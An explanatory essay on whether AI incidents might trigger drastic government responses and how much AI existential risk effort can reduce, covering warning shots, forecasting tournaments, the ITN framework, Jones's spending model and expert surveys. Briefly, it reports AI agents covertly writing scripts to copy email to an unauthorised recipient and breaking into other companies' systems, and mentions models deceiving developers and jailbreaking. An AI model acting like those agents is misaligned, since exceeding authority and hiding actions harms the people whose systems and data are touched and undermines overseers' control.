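# Drastic responses to AI incidents, and how far people think AI risk can be reduced

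## The question and the ideas it needs

Many people who study artificial intelligence, and several heads of the companies that build it, think advanced AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad. Those who accept the risk disagree widely about whether anything can lower it. Some expect every effort to change almost nothing, while others expect a serious AI accident to frighten governments into action strong enough to change the outcome.

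Suppose Anna and Ben both put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Anna says that nothing we do will change that probability by more than 0.01 percentage points, so it could fall to 19.99% at best. Ben says that one bad incident could lead governments to stop the race to build more powerful systems. It seems that they can't both be right.

They may not disagree. Anna is estimating how much lower the risk is if some group does its work than if it does not. Ben is estimating how governments would react if an AI system did something frightening, and both the incident and the reaction could happen whether or not any particular charity, research team or campaign existed. If Ben is right, the 20% they both gave already includes his scenario, because it averages over futures where governments stop and futures where they carry on. Anna can accept all of that and still think her own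 work makes a stop only slightly more likely, and so reduces the risk very little, even though a stop would reduce it a lot.

There is a related dispute that is real, and it depends on whom Anna means by "we". If she means herself, her employer or even the whole field of AI safety, Ben has not contradicted her. If she means humanity, including governments, stopping the race is one of the things "we" could do, so she must think either that governments will not stop or that stopping would not help. Ben should ask her which she thinks.

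Some real people think as Ben does. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels relays a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about the unnamed head of an AI company. The executive expected no effective government intervention until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". He regarded that as the best case, because the alternative was no intervention and a bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. One man's second-hand remark is weak evidence of what executives in general believe, but the position is coherent. Russell also says that company heads put the chance of extinction at anything from 10% to 50%, so Anna and Ben's 20% is not unusual among people who worry about this.

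### Catastrophes, incidents and warning shots

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples would be a virus that killed everyone, or a world in which AI systems held all the power and people lived on, perhaps in comfort, but could never regain control. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because it did not destroy humanity's long-run prospects.

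Humanity can lose its prospects well before anyone notices. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raises roughly the possibility that *humans might be doomed and happy*, because AI development may pass a point of no return while daily life still seems fine. Anyone who counts on an incident to rouse governments therefore needs it to happen before that point, since a later one would come too late, however shocking it was.

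An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what it was authorised to do. In November 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed an incident involving one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and no email went out. The event counts as an incident because the agent exceeded its authority, even though nobody was harmed.

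Official definitions are often narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events that actually lead to injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* classes an event that could have led to harm as a "hazard", which would include the email scripts. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, falls somewhere in between. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists an amendment that limited certain categories of "critical safety incident" to events that actually result in harm, but the term also covers a model that deceives its developer.

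The wider definition suits this question better, because an event without victims can still reveal a lot about what a more capable system might do. But "incident" then covers both an unsent email and a national blackout, so one has to state the severity separately each time. One grave kind of incident is called loss of control. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel described it in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

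A warning shot is an incident short of existential catastrophe that people take as evidence that a far worse one is possible. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, gives a hypothetical example in which a rogue AI system shuts down electrical grids in several countries for a week before anyone contains it. That would be a warning shot if people concluded that a later system might do much more damage and never be contained.

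Writers use "warning shot" in very different ways, and the differences matter to Ben's claim. The Option Space includes any event that makes extreme future risks salient, harmful or not, so the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 qualifies, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 arguably does too. *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, restricts the term to a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else has seen it too. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning shot as "convincing" only if more than half of policy-makers come to want AI development stopped.

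The demanding definitions count an incident as a warning shot only if it succeeds. If a warning shot reduces risk by definition, there is no point in asking whether one would reduce risk, and the only uncertainty is whether one will occur. A better definition allows for a warning shot that fails. After the week without electricity, for example, people might draw the right lesson and their governments might still do nothing.

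People might also draw the opposite lesson. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points to the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, which some people read as proof that the world came close to disaster and others as proof that the danger was never serious, since no war followed. People could disagree in the same way about an AI system that tries something terrible and fails clumsily. Whether an event will be a warning shot therefore depends on how people interpret it, particularly those with the power to act, and not only on the damage.

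### Drastic responses and counterfactual impact

A drastic response is an action taken after an incident that halts or sharply restricts AI development or use and has large, visible downsides. An example would be an agreement among governments to forbid training any AI system above a certain size, with inspectors who can close violators' data centres.

Nuclear power illustrates which responses count as drastic. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths. Yet The Option Space recounts that US utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and that regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse, and within five months it led to two binding international conventions. These committed states to report nuclear accidents promptly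 and to help one another afterwards, but not to stop building reactors. By the definition above, what happened to American nuclear power was drastic, while the two conventions were not, even though they were fast and binding.

Some of the actions taken in 2026 are only borderline drastic. OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, which is a marginal case at most. A drastic response must also be a response to an incident. In late November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. That summer's incidents may have made the decision easier, but on his account it was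 a precaution.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. Suppose a campaign group drafts a law to halt large training runs, and the legislature passes it after an incident. Suppose also that without the group's draft, the legislature would have passed much the same law a month later, using somebody else's text. The halt may have reduced the risk enormously, but the group's counterfactual impact is only the extra month of protection, plus any benefit from its wording.

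The same test applies to incidents. Rising costs and weak growth in demand for electricity were already hurting American nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so utilities would have cancelled some reactors without it. Attributing every later cancellation to the accident therefore overstates its effect. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe the 1980s without the accident.

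### Who makes the estimates, and why nobody can check them

Four groups produce most of the numbers in this debate. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. AI researchers know the technology firsthand and mostly give their figures in surveys. People who work on AI safety have often thought longest about how a catastrophe could happen, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried about the risk, which is a reason to treat their averages with some care. Grantmakers are the foundations and funds that pay for work on the problem. They have the most use for a number like Anna's, because knowing that the risk is 20% does not help them choose which of two projects to fund.

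The largest attempt to compare such judgments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers had the two groups talk to each other and offered prizes for accuracy. In most categories of risk, the disagreement between the groups did not shrink, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported. It should have shrunk if it had come from missing information or careless reasoning.

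Of the tournament's 172 short-term questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

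The data do not show that the experts are also nearer the truth about catastrophe. The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The missed forecasts on AI are a fair objection to any low estimate of risk that assumes slow progress, but they do not establish whose estimate is right.

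No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody has a record of predicting them, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the predictions. Estimates of how much an effort reduces the risk are even harder to check. A century that ends well would be consistent with a risk of 20%, 19.99% or 1%. Anna's number also depends on what would have happened without the effort, which even a complete history of the century would not show. People can test such estimates for consistency and check some of the steps behind them, such as whether governments act after incidents, but they cannot check the estimates directly.

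### Three questions in place of one

The disagreement is easier to assess as three questions, because different evidence bears on each. Will an AI incident provoke a drastic response? Would that response lower the risk? How much can people's efforts change either answer?

Whether an AI incident will provoke a drastic response depends on how governments, companies and the public behave. Past accidents in other industries and the record of AI incidents so far are relevant. Ben's claim is about this question, not about whether stopping the race would make anyone safer.

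People who agree that governments might act still disagree about whether it would help. In Gardels's account, Russell thinks the problem is timing, because most of the people Russell talks to believe AI will escape human control before researchers work out how to control it. If so, a halt could give researchers the time they need, provided they use it. Amodei has called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He favours slowing down instead. If he is right about authoritarian states, a badly designed halt could succeed politically and still increase the risk.

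Anna's claim is about effort. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives one reason effort could matter: people may be willing to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight only after a concrete incident, so earlier work on them could look useless for years and then matter a great deal over a few weeks. But many other people may also have plans ready, and a frightened government may act without consulting any of them. Someone could consistently answer that an incident will very probably bring a drastic response, that the response would halve the risk, and that no single organisation can do much about either. Anna would say this if Ben persuaded her of everything he believes.

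These questions became practical in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU lists further break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training afterwards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

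## What an estimate of effectiveness measures

Anna thought that the risk could fall from 20% to 19.99% at best. This is an absolute reduction, the fall in the probability of catastrophe in percentage points. Absolute reductions are often so small that people count them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Anna's estimate is at most one basis point. A relative reduction is the same fall as a share of the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe without the intervention. Anna's relative reduction is at most 0.01 divided by 20, or 0.05%.

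The choice between relative and absolute measures matters because people's baseline forecasts differ so much, with some near 20% and others near 0.12%. Suppose a research programme cuts a 20% risk by 5% in relative terms. The risk falls to 19%, an absolute reduction of one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Suppose someone else puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks a treaty would halve it. The risk would fall to 0.06%, an absolute reduction of six basis points. The treaty's relative reduction is ten times that of the research programme, but its absolute reduction is about a seventeenth as large.

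A small absolute reduction can therefore mean that the risk is hard to reduce or that it was small to begin with. A reduction of six basis points would halve a 0.12% risk but barely change a 20% risk. Someone who starts from 0.12% can never report an absolute reduction above 12 basis points, however effective they think treaties would be. If a survey recorded only absolute reductions, its results would not distinguish them from people who think AI is very dangerous and nothing can be done.

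The absolute reduction is still the right measure for deciding whether an effort is worth doing. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one basis point saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, since roughly eight billion people are alive. Anna might call her own number "close to zero" even though a reduction of that size would be one of the best things a charity could achieve.

### Marginal and total effects

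An estimate also depends on how much effort it covers. The total effect is the difference between all of an effort and none of it, while the marginal effect is the difference a little more effort would make now. A city's fire service may save hundreds of lives a year even if one more fire engine would save nobody. Someone could believe that AI safety research as a whole has brought the risk down from 30% to 20%, and that one more researcher would lower it by a tiny fraction of a basis point.

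A donor choosing between charities needs to know the marginal effect, while a government deciding whether to regulate AI at all needs something closer to the total effect. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that the marginal effect of a dollar usually shrinks as a field grows, because people take the best opportunities first.

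### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Grantmakers often split the marginal effect into three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the factors as ratios in 2014, and EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives them as follows:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
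- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar.

Here is an example with invented figures. The problem is a 20% risk of catastrophe, so solving 1% of it removes 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the resources would solve 1% of the problem, so a 1% increase solves roughly 0.01%. The world spends $100 million a year on it, so an extra $1 million is a 1% increase. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.01 by 1 shows that the extra $1 million reduces the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or a fifth of a basis point. If the world already spent $10 billion a year, the same $1 million would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much.

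A problem can score high on importance and low on tractability because importance measures how good a solution would be, whether or not anyone can find one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which in some way causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but is very hard to stop, many scientists believe. Tractability can also be low because other people are already solving the problem for reasons of their own. If AI companies fix unreliable models because customers complain, they will already have tried many of the ideas that a safety charity would fund.

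*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates how low tractability can plausibly go by starting with a problem that people would have a 10% chance of solving if they doubled their resources. If every further doubling helps equally, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The essay argues that most problems with a solution are easier than that, and gives the example that humanity would probably have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars with a thousand times the resources.

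We can judge how pessimistic Anna is by comparing her estimate with the essay's reference point, which is that doubling all the work on AI risk would lower a 20% risk by two percentage points. If she means that doubling the whole field's effort would lower the risk by one basis point, she is claiming that AI risk is 200 times less tractable than the reference point implies, and she needs a special reason. But if she means that an organisation adding half a percent to the field's resources would lower it by that much, her estimate is ordinary, because the reference point implies a fall of a little over one basis point.

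The essay lists some special reasons why more work on a problem might achieve little, such as the problem having no solution even in theory, or nobody having a plan for solving it. One commenter reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, sees no promising way to approach the core of the AI problem. If that is right, adding researchers could achieve very little, however large the risk.

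Each doubling of spending may also not bring the same gain. Another commenter points out that when COVID-19 appeared, going from $1 million to $2 million could not have given the world a vaccine, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion could. Early spending on such a problem looks worthless if only its direct effect is counted, but it can still help by leading others to spend more later. The framework suits this kind of problem badly because it treats neglect as a good sign, when a neglected problem may be far below the level of spending needed to make progress. *Against neglectedness* argues more generally that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

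Estimates of tractability are also averages over possible outcomes. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. I expect this averaging to matter most when an action could backfire. According to another comment on the tractability essay, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, said that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. An intervention with an average effect near zero could then still do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and it would be very useful to find out which.

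### The baseline problem

So far the baseline risk has been a given. In practice, people usually take it from a forecast, which normally already includes the effect of the expected response, as Anna and Ben's 20% does.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He explicitly assumed that humanity would come to take the danger seriously and make substantial efforts to reduce it. Under business as usual, he thought the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three. On his numbers, the response he expects reduces the risk by around 17 percentage points. His one-in-six estimate is therefore not a reason for humanity to relax, because it depends on those efforts being made.

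The same problem makes low forecasts hard to interpret. Imagine that Clara and David both put the risk from AI at 1%. Clara thinks that AI systems will never be capable of much harm, and would say 1% whatever governments did. David thinks that the risk would be 10% if governments did nothing and zero if they acted firmly. He is 90% sure that they will act, which leaves a one in ten chance of a 10% risk. Their forecasts match, but only David thinks that a firm response would reduce the risk. His forecast is low because he expects governments to act, so it does not show that action is unneeded. If governments take it as a reason not to act, the forecast will turn out to be too low.

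The remedy is to ask forecasters for two numbers, the risk with a given response and the risk without it. This matters most for large responses. A single forecast is a good enough baseline for judging one small charity, because removing the charity would barely change it. But if a forecaster already half expects a worldwide halt, the forecast includes some of the halt's effect and is a bad baseline for judging it.

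Forecasts can also depend on conditions that have nothing to do with the response. In the podcast interview *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord split his 10% figure for AI into a 50% chance that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. A safety technique that halved the 20% chance to 10% would lower the overall risk from 10% to 5%. Its inventor could accurately report a reduction of ten percentage points, given that such a system exists, or of five points overall.

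A falling forecast does not show that an effort worked. Ord's 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* separates risks that people have lowered from risks that turn out to have been lower all along. His example is climate change. People kept carbon emissions below what they would have been under business as usual, which reduced the danger. Scientists also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a given amount of carbon causes, which made extreme warming look less likely without changing the climate. If forecasts of AI catastrophe halve over the next five years, safety researchers will be tempted to take credit that they may or may not deserve.

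### Jones's model

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, put several of these quantities into one formula. It gives the risk of extinction, δ, after each person spends an amount x on reducing it:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove. N is the number of people, and α sets how quickly their spending reduces the risk. The term exp(−αNx) equals 1 when spending is zero and shrinks towards 0 as spending grows. The risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ0, however much people spend.

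Few people have intuitions about α, so Jones sets it using ξ, the share of the removable risk that the world would eliminate by spending one year's GDP. In his main case, δ0 is 1% and both φ and ξ are 0.5, so no amount of spending could bring the risk below 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable 0.5 percentage points, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

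The formula separates two kinds of pessimism. Someone with a low φ thinks most of the risk will remain whatever anyone does, while someone with a low ξ thinks people could remove it, but only by spending an enormous amount. The table varies φ and ξ in turn, with δ0 at 1%. The risk after spending a year's GDP and the lowest possible risk follow from the formula. The last two columns give Jones's calculation of the best annual spending over ten years, as a share of GDP, and the risk that would remain.

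| φ | ξ | Risk after spending a year's GDP | Lowest possible risk | Best spending per year | Risk at that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75% | 0.50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90% | 0.80% | 5.9% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60% | 0.20% | 20.8% of GDP | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90% | 0.50% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 12.5% of GDP | 0.57% |

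Lowering either φ or ξ to 0.2 has the same effect on how much spending a year's GDP would achieve. A person who thinks φ is low and a person who thinks ξ is low could therefore give the same estimate, yet disagree about whether better methods could help. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the best level of spending because reducing the risk becomes cheaper, so a recommendation to spend less doesn't always mean that spending works badly.

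In this model, the marginal effect of spending shrinks as spending rises. In the main case, the first 1% of GDP a year reduces risk by a little over three basis points. When the world is spending 15.8%, another 1% reduces it by about one basis point.

The recommended sums are so large because people value their lives highly. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones gives no weight to future generations in his main case, so these sums reflect only the interests of people alive today.

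Even tiny effects can justify a lot of spending on this basis. In a rougher calculation, Jones supposes that spending 1% more would reduce the probability of extinction by 0.01%. He means 0.01% of the risk itself, so a 1% risk would fall to 0.9999%. A fall of 0.01 percentage points would be a hundred times larger. The effect he assumes still supports spending about 1.8% of GDP.

Below a certain point, though, the best amount to spend is nothing. In Jones's main case, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. He multiplies this by ξ (0.5) and by the ten years available for spending, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. Spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. With φ at 0.2, the result is 1.2 and the best spending is still 5.9% of GDP. With φ at 0.1, the result is 0.6 and the best spending is zero. Making ξ five times smaller has the same effect, as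 does Jones's third option, making δ0 five times smaller.

The same test works for the two forecasts from the start of this section. With a δ0 of 0.12%, the result is 0.36, so people should spend nothing even though half of the risk is removable. With a δ0 of 20%, the result is 60, and spending nothing would be best only if φ were below 1%. The 20% case stretches the model, since Jones never tries a risk above 10%. Still, it suggests that anyone who accepts that forecast and thinks society should spend nothing must believe that almost none of the risk is removable, or that removing it is extraordinarily expensive.

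Anna doesn't have to believe that. If she is talking about one charity, her basis point is almost no evidence about φ, which covers everything society could buy, possibly even a halt to AI development. Jones treats the output that the United States lost during the COVID-19 pandemic, about 4% of GDP, as spending on safety, and his slides from August 2025 mention slowing AI down as a possible strategy. But spending can only lower the risk in his formula, so it cannot represent a halt that backfires. His δ0 is also the risk with no mitigation, so a forecast like David's, which already includes a response, is too low to use for it.

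Nobody has measured φ or ξ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that they thought pragmatic interventions and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks without eliminating them. Their view puts φ somewhere between 0 and 1 but doesn't give a narrower range.

Jones deals with this by running 10 million simulations. He draws δ0 evenly from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, and also varies the value of life and the number of years before the risk arrives. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. If δ0 can go as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of simulations where it is zero falls to 13%. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, a conclusion he kept in the published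 book chapter. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

The 65% is the probability that such spending is justified only for someone who shares Jones's uncertainty about every input. Jones draws φ evenly from 0 to 1, which assumes that it is as likely to be above a half as below. Someone who has concluded that φ is probably under 0.1 should expect many more zeros, and the simulations give them no reason to change their mind, because Jones assumed the values of φ.

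## The estimates people have given

Hardly anyone has asked forecasters how much a particular response would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Most of the estimates on record are for related questions, such as what a reduction would be worth, how much the AI safety field has achieved, or how likely a catastrophe is under two sets of conditions. Some look hopeless and others very hopeful, mainly because people were answering different questions.

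### The price of a basis point

In November 2021 a user called Linch asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, how much donors should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) lists Linch's own answer as $100 million to $1 billion and another user's as $3.5 billion. Sempere had answered more than $70 billion, at least 700 times Linch's lower figure.

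Much of that spread comes from how people value lives, not from what anyone can achieve, because the two higher answers put a price on the lives that a basis point of risk reduction would save. Paying $3.5 billion to save 800,000 lives comes to about $4,400 a life, close to what the cheapest global health work costs, while $70 billion comes to nearly $90,000 a life. Jones uses a figure of $10 million a life from American agencies, which would make the same basis point worth $8 trillion. These figures estimate what a basis point would be worth, and it may not be possible to buy one at that price or at any price.

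Linch was considering a narrower question about which offers donors with limited money should accept. Linch was comfortable with $100 million per basis point, leaned towards $300 million if a grant couldn't wait, leaned against $1 billion, and opposed anything far above $10 billion.

Sempere thinks people often confuse value with willingness to pay. For example, he once estimated that a good pair of headphones was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he had no reason to pay that much when shops sold excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, donors should pay no more for a basis point of risk reduction than it costs through the best projects available to them. A sensible willingness to pay is therefore an indirect estimate of that cost. Linch's range is arguably such an estimate, because Linch worked backwards from a project that people had recently come to think was worth funding.

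This is still weak evidence. By September 2022 Linch was calling the figures off-the-cuff, suspected that the true cost was higher, and worried that other people would build on them. According to Sempere, at least one other person did, so two similar estimates in this debate may both come from Linch's figures.

Sempere derived his own thresholds from two extreme cases, some years before he published them. In the first, he supposes that donors who care about existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion, and that the total risk is 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. If they could eliminate the risk by spending all of it, they would pay about $5.4 million per basis point, so he would eagerly fund anything that cheap. In the second, he imagines 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. That comes to around $3 billion per basis point, and he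 would turn down anything that costs more.

Sempere estimates what real work achieves, which neither extreme does. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points. He assumes a community of 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. This gives a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of about $27 million.

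That range is based on his guess about the community's effect. He thought the effect was not completely insignificant but definitely below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper bound. He counted only the good the community has done, although he thinks it may have done harm overall by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected the true reduction could be larger.

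If lowering the risk by one basis point costs $27 million, a charity that spends $10 million a year would lower it by a little over a third of a basis point each year. If it costs $1 billion, the charity would lower the risk by a hundredth of a basis point each year. By these figures too, Anna's ceiling of one basis point is ordinary for a single organisation.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, has built a model that allows for a chance that an AI safety project does nothing or makes things worse. Sempere gives its default settings as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but a 0.6% reduction is 60 basis points, which works out to $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The defaults may also have changed since he looked at them.

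The chance of harm can matter more than the size of the benefit. Suppose a $100 million project has a 90% chance of doing nothing, a 7% chance of lowering the risk by ten basis points and a 3% chance of raising it by ten. On average it lowers the risk by 0.4 basis points, at a price of $250 million per basis point. If the chance of harm were 6% instead of 3%, a difference few people could detect, the average would drop to 0.1 basis points and the price would rise to $1 billion per basis point.

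### What a much larger effort could remove

The most hopeful estimates concern efforts far bigger than any one organisation's. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them replied. The researcher first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The median was 30% when the researcher asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

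Together, the medians suggest that enough research could remove about two thirds of the risk from AI systems that don't do what people want. This is a rough reading because the two questions overlap but neither contains the other, and individual answers varied a lot. One person gave 25% and 30%, reasoning that a civilisation willing to do that much research would also be willing to give up some speed and efficiency. Another gave 20% and 50%, because much of the important work is in how people deploy AI, which the question about research left out.

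For "enough", the survey's notes suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as software copies of human minds, who work on safety for what feels to them like 200 years, well before anyone builds human-level AI. That is two million researcher-years. If all this work removes 2,000 basis points of risk, each researcher-year removes a thousandth of a basis point on average. The earliest work would probably reduce the risk by more than this average, but one more researcher would still barely change it.

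The people who replied may not be typical of the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* pointed out that earlier AI surveys could have missed people who thought the whole issue was stupid and didn't respond. This survey, with a response rate of 38%, has the same weakness. The answers also varied greatly by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute averaged 80%, while people who named another employer averaged about 28%.

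These estimates are unstable. A second survey that year, with 75 respondents from an overlapping group of organisations, gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. The first survey's median was 20% for only the part of that risk that more research could prevent. Different wording and a different mix of organisations may explain some of the gap, but the 20% is incomplete as a summary of the field's view without the second survey.

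More recent work covers measures that governments and companies could actually take. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts compared a business-as-usual scenario, with no new measures aimed at AI risks, to one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

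Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They expected the mitigations to make all 24 less severe. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, fell from 21.5% to 12%. The estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the one for AI systems pursuing the wrong goals fell by eight points to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10% even with the mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

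For most of the risks whose figures appear above, cheap measures cut the danger by 40% to 60%, so the study is less pessimistic than headlines about the five risks that stayed above 10% suggest. The study warns that the largest falls may partly reflect high starting numbers, which have further to fall. Relative reductions partly correct for this, and they are still large.

But the threshold for "catastrophe" here is much lower than for existential catastrophe. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so about five such years would exceed the financial threshold. The researchers also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so each expert may have pictured a different set of policies, and the results don't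 show which policy would work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* avoids that problem by naming the safeguards. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The institute's fuller description of the safeguards adds a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models' weights closed, so that nobody can download a model and strip out its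 protections.

The safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%, and removed almost nine tenths of the increase that AI had caused. This is the clearest estimate on record that a defined response to an AI danger would work, possibly because someone who wants to make a virus usually needs both instructions and materials, so there are identifiable places to stop them. An AI system trying to escape human control may not depend on a supplier that a government can regulate.

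The experts also assumed that the safeguards were already in place. Their 68% doesn't include the chance that a legislature passes a screening law, or how much any campaigner changes that chance. Most of them thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That mistake doesn't directly undermine the 68%, which is an estimate of what happens once AI can do these things, but it is a reason for caution about how well the experts understood the technology.

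### Forecasts of the risk itself

Other studies supply the baseline, by forecasting how likely a catastrophe is without naming a response.

The 20% and 0.12% figures used earlier as examples of high and low forecasts come from a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about the results. He thought that the two groups had largely understood each other's arguments and that more hours of debate would not have led them to agree.

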